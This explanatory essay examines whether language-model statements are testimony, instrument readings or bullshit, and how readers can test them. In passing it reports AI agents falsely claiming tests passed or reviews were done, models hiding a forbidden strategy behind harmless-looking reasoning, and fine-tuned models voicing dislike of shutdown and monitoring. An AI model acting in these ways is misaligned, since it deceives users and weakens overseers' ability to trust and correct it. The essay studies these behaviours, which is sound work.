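Training matters as much as the prompt. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B, after pretraining alone, reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. In another model, whose developers had published its intermediate versions, they traced the ability to tell the two cases apart to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training only on good replies didn't produce this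 ability.

Training can also suppress true reports, apparently because models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. When researchers weakened the internal activity behind Gemma's learned refusals, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model's internal activity could therefore have supported a correct report in many of the cases where it originally gave a false denial.

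### What happens inside the model

Macar and colleagues traced detection to features that respond to an injection and suppress "gate" features, which otherwise lead the model to answer no. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known answers suppress a default refusal. Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which may explain how a model can detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

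In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a stricter task. They gave three smaller models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only its first token counted, so it couldn't pick up clues from its own reply.

| Model | Correct word after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
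|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time, but the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. Performance also depended on the labels. When the researchers numbered the words in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

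Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate" heads, 3–4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads influenced which word it named. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second word. Restoring normal activity in the gate heads made the model more likely to answer "none".

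Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an oddity can be a form of introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply turn the change into a word. The disagreement is partly about what to call this ability, since both sides accept that some models can detect some injections. But Singh and colleagues could reply that a model that passes a signal through two stages is still only relaying it. The experiment shows which parts of the model carry the signal, but not whether any part represents it as a fact about the model's own state.

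### Statements about feelings and consciousness

These experiments concern artificial changes to a model's activations. Models also write that they find a problem interesting, or that there is something it is like to be them, and it is much harder to say what would make those statements true. The model Lindsey tested sometimes claimed emotional reactions when he injected patterns related to shutdown or appreciation. He says his experiment can't confirm those claims and advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from it.

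It is hard to show that a model's statement about a feeling depends on any internal state, and also hard to show that the model feels anything when it is in that state. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Lindsey thinks his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, but says they don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. On some theories, a conscious being must represent its own mental states, so clear evidence that a model does this would matter a great deal. The same evidence might not matter at all on theories that tie consciousness to biology.

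Training strongly affects what models say about their internal states. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes how researchers trained models further on text that claimed consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a desire for lasting memory and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, none of which appeared in the added text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models. The training may have brought out existing preferences, but a simpler explanation is that conscious machines in fiction often fear being switched off, and a model that has learned to write as one could reproduce the rest of the character.

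Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls the general problem a "credibility trap". Whether a company trains a model to claim consciousness or to deny it, the model's statement is equally suspect. Training it to express uncertainty doesn't help, because the uncertainty may also be a trained performance. The model would probably write much the same thing whether or not it was conscious, so its statement is weak evidence either way. The result from Macar and colleagues gives a specific reason to be wary of denials, because it shows that training can make a model deny something its internal activity could have revealed. Those researchers could check the model's denials because they knew about the injection, but nobody has an independent way to check a denial of consciousness.

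Petruzella argues that ignoring everything a model says about its inner states is also a mistake. People challenge models' statements about history or law, accept corrections to them and act on them. They even take "I'm uncertain about this claim" seriously, but they tend to dismiss "I find this problem interesting" without examining it. He suspects they dismiss it because taking such a statement seriously could create moral obligations.

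A model's statement of uncertainty can be compared with how often its answers are right, but nobody can check a report of a feeling that way. Petruzella grants that this difference is real but considers it less decisive than it looks. It justifies giving the two kinds of statement different weight, whatever people's motives are, but not a rule that reports of feelings can never count. Anyone who followed that rule would hold the same view whatever later experiments found. Petruzella asks only that people evaluate the reports by the usual standards, and allows that they may deserve very little belief. If researchers had dismissed every report of an internal state in advance, they would have had no reason to inject the word "bread" and ask what the model noticed.

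## Whether a model's statement is testimony, an instrument reading or neither

A woman writing a history of her village asks a chat program when the mill burned down, and it answers 1874. Philosophers would say she was relying on testimony if a neighbour had told her, and on an instrument if she had read a temperature off a thermometer. The program's answer is worded like the neighbour's but comes from a machine, and philosophers disagree about which comparison fits. The choice affects what she should ask next, because a neighbour may be lying or misremembering, while a thermometer can only be inaccurate.

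### Why anyone's word is a reason to believe

Reductionists think a hearer is justified in relying on other people's statements only if her own experience and reasoning give her evidence that such statements are usually true. David Hume called reliance on eyewitnesses a "species of reasoning" (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). The usual objection is that nobody has enough evidence of this kind. A child believes her parents long before she can check what they tell her, and adults never check most of what they read. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this "insufficient inductive base" among the arguments against requiring such evidence.

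The objection is easier to meet for a language model, because a researcher can ask it thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a neighbour would agree to answer. Reductionists also never required a speaker to have anything at stake. But a good record on Mexican generals is weak evidence that the model is reliable about mills, and the company may replace the model next month. The woman needs a record on questions like hers, which she probably doesn't have.

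Anti-reductionists hold that testimony is itself a source of warrant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. On a common version, a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could learn a language whose speakers mostly said false things, because a child learns the word "rain" by hearing it when it rains. Tyler Burge argued that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source tends to say true things.

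Coady's argument gives some support for trusting the human writing a model learns from, but none for trusting a date the model has guessed. Burge's inference from an intelligible statement to a rational source is even less safe here, because a model can write an intelligible report of a fire without any facts about it. In any case, a reason for doubt overrides the default of believing what we are told, and anyone who knows that models guess at obscure dates already has such a reason.

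On the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something not only gives you evidence but also invites you to rely on her and accepts responsibility if she is wrong. This explains why the victim of a lie feels wronged and not merely misinformed. A model can write "I promise", but it loses no friend or job if the promise is empty, and it may keep no trace of the conversation. A company could take responsibility for what the model says instead. If an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers about refunds, the customers have a real assurance, though it comes from the airline. The airline can make a statement about a refund true by paying it, but no company can do the same for a statement about the past, such as that a mill burned down in 1874.

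Even among people, a speaker's assurance doesn't seem to be what makes a statement credible. Someone who overhears a neighbour through an open window has as much reason to believe him as the woman he is talking to, although the neighbour has promised the eavesdropper nothing. Accountability probably makes statements more accurate mainly because people take more care when they will have to answer for a mistake. A model has no such motive of its own, but a company that fears complaints may train it to make fewer mistakes.

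### Whether a machine can testify

Many philosophers conclude that machines can't testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this conclusion: a testifier must intend to convey something, other people must be able to judge her as rational and responsible, and she must be someone they could trust. Sanford Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that trust can be betrayed, as by a friend, while someone who relies on a shelf is only disappointed if it collapses.

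Elizabeth Fricker describes automated announcements at railway stations as "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making statements when nobody is. But as Freiman reports, she also accepts that a traveller who finds out that the voice is automated still has just as good a reason to believe it. This weakens the case for making intention essential. If the traveller's reason is just as good after the discovery, it must come from something other than a speaker's intention, presumably how well the railway's system tracks its trains.

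Freiman considers the traditional concept of testimony too human-centred to describe what people now learn from machines. He points out that readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, although she did not directly intend anyone to read them. He proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must convey a statement; an AI must have generated it and software delivered it, with no other person directly involved; and the hearer must experience it much as she would a person's testimony. He directs questions about intention and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the machine.

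The condition about the hearer's experience makes the concept depend on presentation. A year spoken aloud in a warm voice is a clearer case of AI-testimony than the same year in a spreadsheet, though it is no more likely to be correct. Freiman's definition also has a larger gap. Under it, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the output meets these conditions and is true. Taken literally, this means that a model gives its user knowledge when it guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right. Freiman probably means only to define a kind of source and leave reliability to other theories, but the woman needs to know whether the model is reliable.

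Other writers have tried to keep the old concept. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that the human-centred assumptions reflect intuitive bias and that testimony doesn't need them. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, discusses Billy Wheeler's criterion that a testifier must be able to deceive or withhold information as the situation requires, and doubts that chat programs have this ability. That doubt is harder to maintain now that researchers have seen models learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while following a forbidden strategy. Wheeler's criterion also has the odd result that a machine could qualify as a testifier by becoming less trustworthy.

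*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that revising the concept does little to answer the questions people have, such as which of several AI systems to believe. It recommends reasoning about models as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are, much as physicists treat gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. The thesis builds on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of such analogies, in which scientists keep track of the features that two things share (molecules and billiard balls both bounce), the features they don't share (molecules have no colour), and those that nobody has yet compared.

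A philosopher with such a list can use the analogy safely, but readers without one may keep treating detail and confidence as signs of truth, as they would with a witness.

### Reading a model like an instrument

If models aren't speakers, they may be more like thermometers. On Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, as Iizuka summarises it, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a proper basis for assuming so, such as past experience with it or advice from somebody who knows. Neither condition requires the instrument to have a mind. This view also fits the best evidence about models, which comes from testing them.

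Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with pointers and dials, whereas a model produces statements. Iizuka replies by looking at what the reader does with the output. Someone who sees a clock at six seconds past 1:55 normally concludes only that it is about 1:55, rather than taking the reading at face value. A reader can treat a statement the same way. The model gave the year 1874 a probability of 0.028 but gave "18", the first two digits, a probability of 0.7. If the woman concludes only that the fire was in the nineteenth century, her conclusion is 25 times as likely as the exact year, according to the model's own figures. But the chat program doesn't show her these figures.

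Readers can also ignore outputs that look wrong. Suppose a model's statements are true with probability a, and a reader judges each one correctly with probability b, believing it if she thinks it true and ignoring it otherwise. Iizuka shows that the probability that a statement is true, given that she believes it, is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 this is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, so a careful reader can get quite reliable beliefs from an unreliable source. But the result depends heavily on b. If the reader does no better than chance, b is 0.5 and the formula gives 60%, the same as if she believed everything. Someone who knows a little about London may notice a wrong date for the Great Fire, but the woman can't tell 1874 from 1891. Iizuka doesn't claim that people can filter as well as in the first example, and warns that they may judge a program badly because they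 unconsciously treat it as a person.

For an instrument to be useful, its readings must be grounded as well as calibrated. Suppose the caretaker in the office building stops writing a time and instead writes every Thursday that there is a 10% chance somebody stayed late. People do stay late on one Thursday in ten, so his notes are perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use them to tell which Thursdays those were.

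A thermometer measures one quantity, so its maker can check it across its whole range. A model answers questions about mills, medicines and its own reasons, and a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models produce text that people often can't distinguish from human judgement, using a mechanism that isn't a form of judgement. The instrument view is right that the woman should ask about accuracy, but she is unlikely to be as detached about a well-written paragraph as she is about a thermometer reading.

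### The charge of bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Bullshit may therefore be true. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

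In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the usual term for a language model's invented statements, "hallucinations", because it suggests that the model sees the world and sometimes sees it wrongly. They think the word will mislead the public and policymakers, because a model aims to produce text that resembles human writing whether or not the text is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what is going on. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and suggest more tentatively that it is hard bullshit too, if a program can have intentions because of how its makers designed it.

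The Philadelphia tip fits the soft version almost perfectly. An agent's report that "all tests pass" when no tests have run is a similar case, at least if the agent learned the phrase because graders rewarded it.

The charge fits less well elsewhere. A model's answer can depend on facts it represents internally, as in the experiment with Dallas and Austin, and companies also reward models in training for correct answers. Hicks and colleagues could reply, probably rightly, that this makes the text true more often without making the model care about the truth. But a source can provide evidence without caring about the truth, as long as its output is sensitive to the truth, as a thermometer's reading is to the temperature.

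Hicks and colleagues could also point out that a thermometer, unlike a model, doesn't produce text that seems to come from somebody who cares about the truth. This is a good reason to avoid the word "hallucination" and to be wary of a model's tone, but it doesn't help the woman decide between the answers 1666 and 1874, because it applies equally to both.

### Passing on knowledge without having any

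The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among the main questions about testimony, whether it can generate knowledge or only transmit it. If it only transmits knowledge, a speaker has to know something before she can pass it on. Most philosophers who write about language models doubt that the models know anything, so on this view people could apparently never learn from a model's testimony.

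Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is a schoolteacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it faithfully from good sources. Because she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it, yet her pupils can come to know it from her lessons. Lackey therefore requires the speaker's statement to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true. A defender of transmission can answer that the biologists knew, and that the teacher only passed their knowledge on to the class.

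Both sides can then accept that people learn from models in the ordinary case. Londoners saw the fire of 1666, other people wrote about it, and the model reproduces what they wrote. A reader can learn the date from the model without the model knowing it, just as they can from a printed encyclopedia. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes models as reliably passing on information whose basis people have already established, but lacking reflective justification, meaning a grasp of why a claim is true. Hila worries that users who get correct answers so easily will stop trying to understand them.

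Models don't reliably pass on facts that appear only once in their training text. Somebody knew when the mill burned down, and the local newspaper printed the date, but that information never reached the woman, because the year the model gave her came from somewhere else.

The two sides do disagree about conclusions that nobody has drawn before. Suppose the woman gives a model the mill's insurance papers and a list of village fires, and it correctly infers that the fire started in the drying room. Nobody earlier in the chain knew that. If her belief is knowledge, a source that knows nothing has helped to generate it, and transmission alone can't explain this. Lackey's approach can, provided the model makes such inferences reliably.

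### Which process has to be reliable

Nearly every view discussed so far involves reliability. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. The theory suits machines because it doesn't depend on intentions or promises.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process the theory refers to. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain that lead to her belief happen only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to the truth. Only a type of process can be reliable, and hers belongs to many types. She is forming a belief by sight, recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object (the window pane). People are good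 at the second and usually bad at the third. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general rule rather than choose a type case by case, give believable verdicts, and describe the process without already judging the belief. A rule that sorted beliefs by whether they had good evidence would fail the last condition. They say that appealing to "the relevant type" without a rule is like explaining that horses win races because they are the suitable type of horse. They conclude that reliabilism's prospects are "worse than bleak". That verdict may be too narrow, because philosophers have recently suggested that every major theory of justification faces the same problem, according to Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality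 Problem*.

The problem is especially clear with language models. Suppose somebody asks a model 80 questions about famous events and 20 about local ones, and that it answers 98% of the first group correctly and 10% of the second. Its overall reliability is

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 80%,

but no single answer came from a group with anything like that reliability. If next month half of the questions are about local events, the overall figure falls to 54%, although the model hasn't changed. Real systems can behave like this. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. Accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65% for another group, so one overall figure would have misled almost everybody.

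Sorting a model's statements by how it produced them is an obvious improvement. The woman can ask whether the model recalled the date or copied it from a document, what kind of task she gave it, and whether any source for the answer was available. This largely meets Conee and Feldman's conditions because the rule is general, it separates 1666 from 1874, and she can usually say whether she supplied a document without first deciding whether the answer is justified.

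It doesn't tell her where to stop sorting. Even statements written from a single transcript range from a witness's own words to a motive that nobody mentioned. James Beebe proposed in 2004 that reliabilists should keep dividing a type until no further division would change its reliability. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied that this would eventually separate all true beliefs from false ones, so every true belief would count as justified. Some reliabilists prefer to count only cases in which both the question and the answer resemble those in the actual case. For the woman, these would be dates of minor local events that a model gave without a source. That seems the right kind of class, though nobody has said exactly how close the resemblance must be.

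Narrow classes also contain fewer checked examples. If a historian has checked 20 such dates and found 18 correct, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A figure from 4,000 assorted questions is far more precise but much less relevant. Sorting by route, task and source therefore doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because the choice of how finely to sort still needs a justification. But it does give a reader a much better estimate than she would get by treating all "language-model output" as one class, and she can improve it as more cases are checked.

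### Remembering, reconstructing and confabulating

A process can be reliable without depending on the event. Philosophers of memory have argued over whether reliability or this dependence matters more. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the older and more influential answer in 1966. As Michaelian and Robins explain in *Beyond the causal theory?*, Martin and Deutscher held that remembering requires a causal connection between a person's experience of an event and how she later represents it. A memory trace left by the experience must sustain this connection.

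In one of Martin and Deutscher's cases, a man has completely forgotten a car accident. A stage hypnotist who knows nothing about it makes his audience, including the man, believe that they have been in an accident, and by coincidence the details match. The man's new belief is true, but he doesn't remember the accident. Sven Bernecker similarly defines something as a confabulation because it lacks the right causal history, not because it is false or unjustified.

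Psychological research suggests that people build their memories partly from general knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory notes that this has intensified the debate over whether the causal theory can still be defended. Kourken Michaelian argues instead that remembering is a way of imagining the past. On his view, remembering requires a system that reliably produces accurate representations, but no trace of the particular event, and people confabulate when the process is unreliable.

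A language model does not remember in the full sense under either theory, because it never experienced the events it describes. We can still apply the two requirements to its sentences if we treat a chain of texts as a substitute for a memory trace.

| What a model writes | Does it depend on the event? | Is the process usually right? |
|---|---|---|
| The Great Fire of London broke out in 1666 (recalled from the weights) | Yes, through many books | Yes |
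| The mill burned down in 1874 (recalled from the weights) | No | No |
| The fire spread quickly through the mill's wooden floors (added from the weights) | No | Probably |
| The mill burned down in 1891 (written from the newspaper report) | Yes, through the report | Yes |
| I inspected the car and found damage to the bumper (added to the officer's narrative) | No | Perhaps |

The requirements differ only on sentences like the one about the wooden floors. The model has learned how mill fires usually go, and most may well have spread quickly. For Bernecker, the sentence would be a confabulation even if it is true, whereas Michaelian's approach could count it as a sound reconstruction. The same applies to the caretaker's "half past six", since he is right nine times out of ten but his answer has no link to that Thursday.

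Which requirement is better depends on what the reader wants to find out. Someone who wants to picture a typical mill fire can accept the wooden floors. The woman writing the village history wants to know what happened at this mill, especially if the fire was unusual. She could learn that only from an account causally linked to the event. For accounts of single events, the causal requirement is therefore more useful for telling reconstruction from confabulation. If there is a link, she can use reliability to judge how far to trust it.

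Writing from a source creates a different kind of link than recall does. Christoph Hoerl compares a person who remembers an event with someone who depends on a diary entry about it. He argues that explaining the difference seems to require the idea that something other than the diary enables the rememberer to represent the event. A model that has the newspaper report in its context resembles the diary reader, and it loses the year if the report is removed. A model that recalls 1666 resembles someone who read the diary long ago and remembers what it said. The diary reader's account is easier to check, because anyone can open the diary.

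### What a story adds to a list of facts

Each sentence in an account may be well linked to the facts, yet the account as a whole may still mislead. Suppose the woman finds four facts in the archives: the owner insured the mill in September 1891, it burned down in November, forty people lost their jobs, and the owner moved away the following spring. She asks a model to turn them into a paragraph. It writes that the owner insured the mill in September, that only two months later it burned down and put forty people out of work, and that by spring he was gone.

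Most readers will now suspect arson, although the paragraph contains no new event. The effect comes partly from selection. If the archives also show that every mill owner in the valley took out insurance that September, leaving this out makes an ordinary purchase look suspicious. The words "only two months later" hint that the events are causally connected. Closure adds to the suspicion, because a story needs an ending, and putting the owner's departure last makes it look like an escape. Checking each sentence against the archives would not expose the accusation, because no single sentence makes it.

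This isn't a reason to prefer lists, because a list can't explain why the mill burned down, and answering such questions is part of a historian's job. A causal story also commits its author to further claims that somebody can check, for example about whether the insurer paid. But the links between the facts need their own support, and a model can take those links from other stories it has read about mills, debts and fires.

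The paragraph is convincing because everything in it fits together, and people often treat this kind of coherence as a sign of truth. Sometimes it is one. Suppose that two old men each have a 60% chance of remembering the year of the fire correctly, and that otherwise each would name one of 19 other years at random. If one of them says 1891, and all 20 years were equally likely beforehand, the probability of 1891 is 60%. If the other independently says 1891 too, it rises to

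0.6² / (0.6² + 19 × (0.4/19)²) ≈ 98%,

because two mistaken men would seldom make the same mistake. If the second man has only repeated what the first told him, the probability stays at 60%, however well their stories agree.

The parts of a model's account are much more like the second case, because the model generates later details, such as the fire engine, to fit the year it has already written. Agreement between sources counts as evidence when they could have disagreed, as the newspaper and the insurance papers could have.

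*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how far a model's coherent explanations can be trusted in two technical jobs. In the first, the model tried to make programs run faster but could see only indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, it attributed a speedup of up to 1.3% to the processor fetching data from slower memory less often, but the rate of such fetches hardly moved from 22.2%. In the second job, the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network and could observe the effects directly. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, though only 60% of its changes helped.

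In Chacón Sartori's experiment, explanations of the same form were right 41% of the time in one job and 90% in the other, so a reader couldn't have used their coherence to decide which to believe. Chacón Sartori also concludes that the relationship between coherence and grounding reverses from one job to the other. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it didn't measure coherence separately. The required format was supposed to keep every explanation coherent, so the reversal was in the gap between successful actions and correct explanations. The jobs also differed in more than how much the model could see.

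The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Chacón Sartori cites, distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and explain a lot, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. Arson is a lovely explanation of the four facts about the mill. How likely it is depends on what the other mill owners did that September, and the paragraph doesn't mention them.

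## How a reader can test a model's account

The woman writing the village history has a paragraph that hints at arson, and she can test it without understanding how the model works inside. The strongest tests compare an account with something outside the model. Tests that only observe the model's behaviour are weaker, and asking the model about itself is the weakest.

### What the model could have had access to

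A reader can start by asking how each fact could have reached the model, which takes a minute and is sometimes decisive. Facts can reach a model only through its weights or its context. If neither could have carried the fact, the model's statement has no basis, however well it reads. For example, an agent's claim that no customer paid twice is unfounded if the agent never read the bank's records.

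To apply this test, a reader needs a list of the documents and tools the model had. She should get the list from the software or its operator, because the model's own description of its sources would also need testing.

However, a model may not have used the information it had access to. The agents in OverclaimBench that falsely claimed to have done a full review were able to open every file. The test finds accounts that have no possible basis, but it misses those in which the model ignored or misread the facts it had.

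### Tracing each claim to a record

Next, the reader splits the account into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "I inspected the car and found damage to the bumper" contains two claims, since an officer can inspect a car and find nothing. The reader then looks for a record of each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or without a source.

A claim "without source" may still be true, because a gap in the record counts against a claim only if the record would have captured the event. An agent's log has a line for every command, so if it has no line for the tests, it contradicts the claim that the agent ran them. The transcript of the conversation in the car park doesn't mention the bumper, but a police officer could have looked at the bumper without mentioning it. The claim about the bumper is only without source, and the reader should look for a photograph.

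When a claim's wording or number matches the source, the reader still has to check what the number measured, which version it came from, and whether a "no" or an "I think" in the source is missing from the account. One agent's paper reported an accuracy of 0.9992, which appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different method. An agent's log counts as a record only if the agent can't alter it.

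Tracing claims catches additions, misquotations and false reports of work. It doesn't catch errors in the record itself, such as the times logged by a lock whose clock is an hour off. It also misses omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to trace. To find omissions, the reader has to go through the record and look for entries that would have changed her mind if the account had included them. The woman would then find in the archives that every mill owner in the valley took out insurance that September.

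### A source that does not depend on the model

A record can be missing or wrong, so the reader should also look for a source that would contradict the model's account if it were false. The newspaper report of the mill fire is such a source. A website that copied the fire's date from a chat program could repeat the model's error, and so could the same model in a new chat.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that asking a model again does little to correct a wrong answer. Tran collected 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice. Asking several more times corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When the user's message contained the right answer, the model corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the wording. Tran chose only errors that the model had repeated when asked again, so the figures don't apply to every mistake a model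 makes. The results were much the same with larger sets of questions and other models.

Giving the model a source helps little unless the source contains the answer. Tran used a search program to find one sentence for each question. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of the persistent errors, while sentences that didn't corrected at most 12%, or 16% with a different way of scoring. In the worst case, unhelpful sentences made a model abandon 70% of its correct answers. Tran suggests checking that a passage contains the answer before relying on it, though he calls this a hypothesis. This check is hard to automate without already having the answer. A person can often do it by reading the passage, and may then not need the model's answer.

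A minor event may have only one independent source, or none. The reader then has to rely on tests of the model itself.

### Asking the same question ten times

A reader can open ten new chats and ask in each one when the mill burned down. The chats must be new because, within a single chat, the model can read its first answer and repeat it. The software must also draw tokens at random, or the model will give the same answer each time even when it is guessing.

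Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They have a model answer a question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

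semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups. If nine answers give 1874 and one gives 1871, the result is

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If the answers split into groups of four, three and three, it is

−(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. A model guessing the year of the mill fire should come close to that maximum, and the woman would see that she can't use any of the answers. The full method weights the answers by their token probabilities, but counting them worked about as well.

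Grouping answers by meaning takes some judgement. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The program counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

A longer account first needs to be split into separate claims, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of that person's life. Farquhar and his co-authors split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then had GPT-4 answer them from scratch. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

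### How well repeated questions detect errors

Researchers usually score such a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues' detector averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Three alternatives, including asking the model to rate its own answer, scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

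Their models are now old, but later studies mostly found similar values. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer small models. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) includes a comparison on Falcon-7B, one of the models in the original study. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeats every time from errors that vary.

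| Study | What it tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six models, five question sets | 0.79 on average |
| Phillips and colleagues | Four small models, trivia | 0.75–0.88 |
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | Falcon-7B, five question sets | 0.67–0.83 |
| Huang and colleagues | Models before assistant training | 0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | Models after assistant training | 0.51 |
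| Tan and colleagues | Errors that vary | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tan and colleagues | Errors that repeat | 0.36–0.54 |

The score of 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the first three rows, because those studies also tested models with assistant training. It may apply mainly to errors to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%, since Huang and his co-authors report it while discussing those. By their counts, such errors made up only about 5–16% of the assistants' mistakes, which seems too few to bring the score for all mistakes down to chance.

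### Errors that come back every time

If a model has learned a wrong date from a book, it will give that date in all ten chats. The answers then form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. The test measures only how stable an answer is, so it can't detect this kind of error. Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledge this limit. They use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change from one draw to the next, and do not claim to detect errors that a model has learned.

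This also explains the scores below 0.5 in the last row of the table. Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first, so such errors have an entropy of about 0 by definition. Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers also have an entropy of 0 and that the rest vary a little. A self-consistent error then ties with a right answer 80% of the time and has lower entropy the other 20%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which means the detector rates these errors as slightly more reliable than right answers.

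More importantly, they found that as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, errors that vary became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Suppose a small model makes 80 errors that vary and 20 that repeat, and a large one makes 20 of each. The large model makes fewer errors, but asking it again would miss half of them, compared with a fifth of the small model's.

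When Huang and colleagues repeated their questions, the assistants gave the same invented name again for 68.4% of their most confident errors. Phillips and colleagues found that accepting only low-entropy answers doesn't reliably keep the error rate below a strict limit, because some answers with an entropy near 0 are still wrong. A reader who asks a model for a date ten times therefore has good reason to reject the date if the answers all differ, but only a modest reason to accept it if they all match.

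In a long account, one false claim can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from several open-weight models. In the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the previous claim was false, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28–34% lower for the later false claims in a run than for the first one. These results fit a model that builds on its own false claims as if they were true, so the woman should ask about the fire engine in a separate chat, without mentioning 1874.

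### Changing the supposed cause

No record lists the reasons for a model's answer, but the reader can test a supposed reason by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes too. Researchers use the same method when they add a hint to a question. The manager who told a model that she liked the first applicant can delete that remark, leave everything else as it was, and ask again in a new chat.

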